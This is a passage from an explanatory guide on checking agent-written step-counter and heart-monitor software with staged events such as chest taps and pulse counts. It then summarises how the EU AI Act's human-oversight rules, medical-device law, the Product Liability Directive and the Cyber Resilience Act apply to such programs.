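| Walks 500 steps just before midnight and 300 just after | About 500 on the first day and 300 on the second | All 800 on one day: the program uses the wrong time zone |
| Takes the watch off for an hour | A gap in the heart rate | A pulse of zero, or a normal-looking pulse that nobody measured |
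| Taps the chest patch sharply twice, ten minutes apart | Two spikes ten minutes apart | Spikes eight minutes apart: the sampling rate is wrong |

The last test can reveal the same error that shortened a 24-hour recording to 19.2 hours, but only if the program draws a chart and calculates its times from the number of readings. If the program shows only a pulse rate, the owner can count beats at the wrist and compare the two.

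The event used to check the software must be large enough to stand out from ordinary measurement error. Miscounting one beat in 30 seconds changes the calculated pulse by two beats a minute, so a short count easily exposes an error of 15 but not an error of one. Over five minutes, the same miscount changes the result by only 0.2. Counting once at rest and once after climbing stairs also helps, because the error from a wrong sampling rate grows with the pulse. If a pulse of 60 is reported as 75, a pulse of 100 is reported as 125.

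Testers cannot stage some events, such as an irregular heartbeat, and counting the pulse at the wrist can miss weak beats when the rhythm is irregular. Software that detects irregular heartbeats therefore needs to be tested on recordings labelled by cardiologists. Passing a test is also weak evidence that the software will still work next year, so the owner should repeat the test after every update or change of device.

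### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. The provider must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article concerns the system in use and does not require anyone to read its code. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules barely address whether people can do what is required of them.

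The Act's original timetable applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so providers should check the current text. A heartbeat detector based on a simple threshold may not count as an AI system under the Act, even if an AI agent wrote it.

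Whether medical-device law applies to software depends on the maker's intended purpose. A step counter for general fitness is normally not a medical device, but software for diagnosing or monitoring a heart condition is. In the EU, such monitoring software generally needs an assessment by an independent body, and any AI in it then usually counts as high-risk. Hospitals may make devices for their own patients under certain conditions, one of which is that no equivalent product on the market meets the need. A nurse who has an agent write a monitoring program should therefore involve the hospital before using it on patients. The US Food and Drug Administration also looks mainly at the intended use.

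The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The manufacturer remains responsible for faults in updates under its control. It cannot avoid liability by arguing that an agent wrote the code or that an employee approved it.

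The Cyber Resilience Act deals with the security of connected products and does not require human oversight of an agent's work. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The main duties, including security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. Devices covered by the EU's medical device rules are exempt.

These rules generally don't cover a program that an owner has an agent write for private use at home, because they apply to commercial supply or professional use. That changes if the owner sells the program or a clinic uses it on patients. Ordinary negligence law still applies at home, for example if a faulty valve program floods the neighbour's flat. The valve's maker is liable for defects in the valve, but can argue that the owner's program caused the damage. It is unsettled whether the company behind the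 build agent would also be liable. The agent is itself software, but the injured person would have to show that it was defective and that the fault did not lie in the owner's request.
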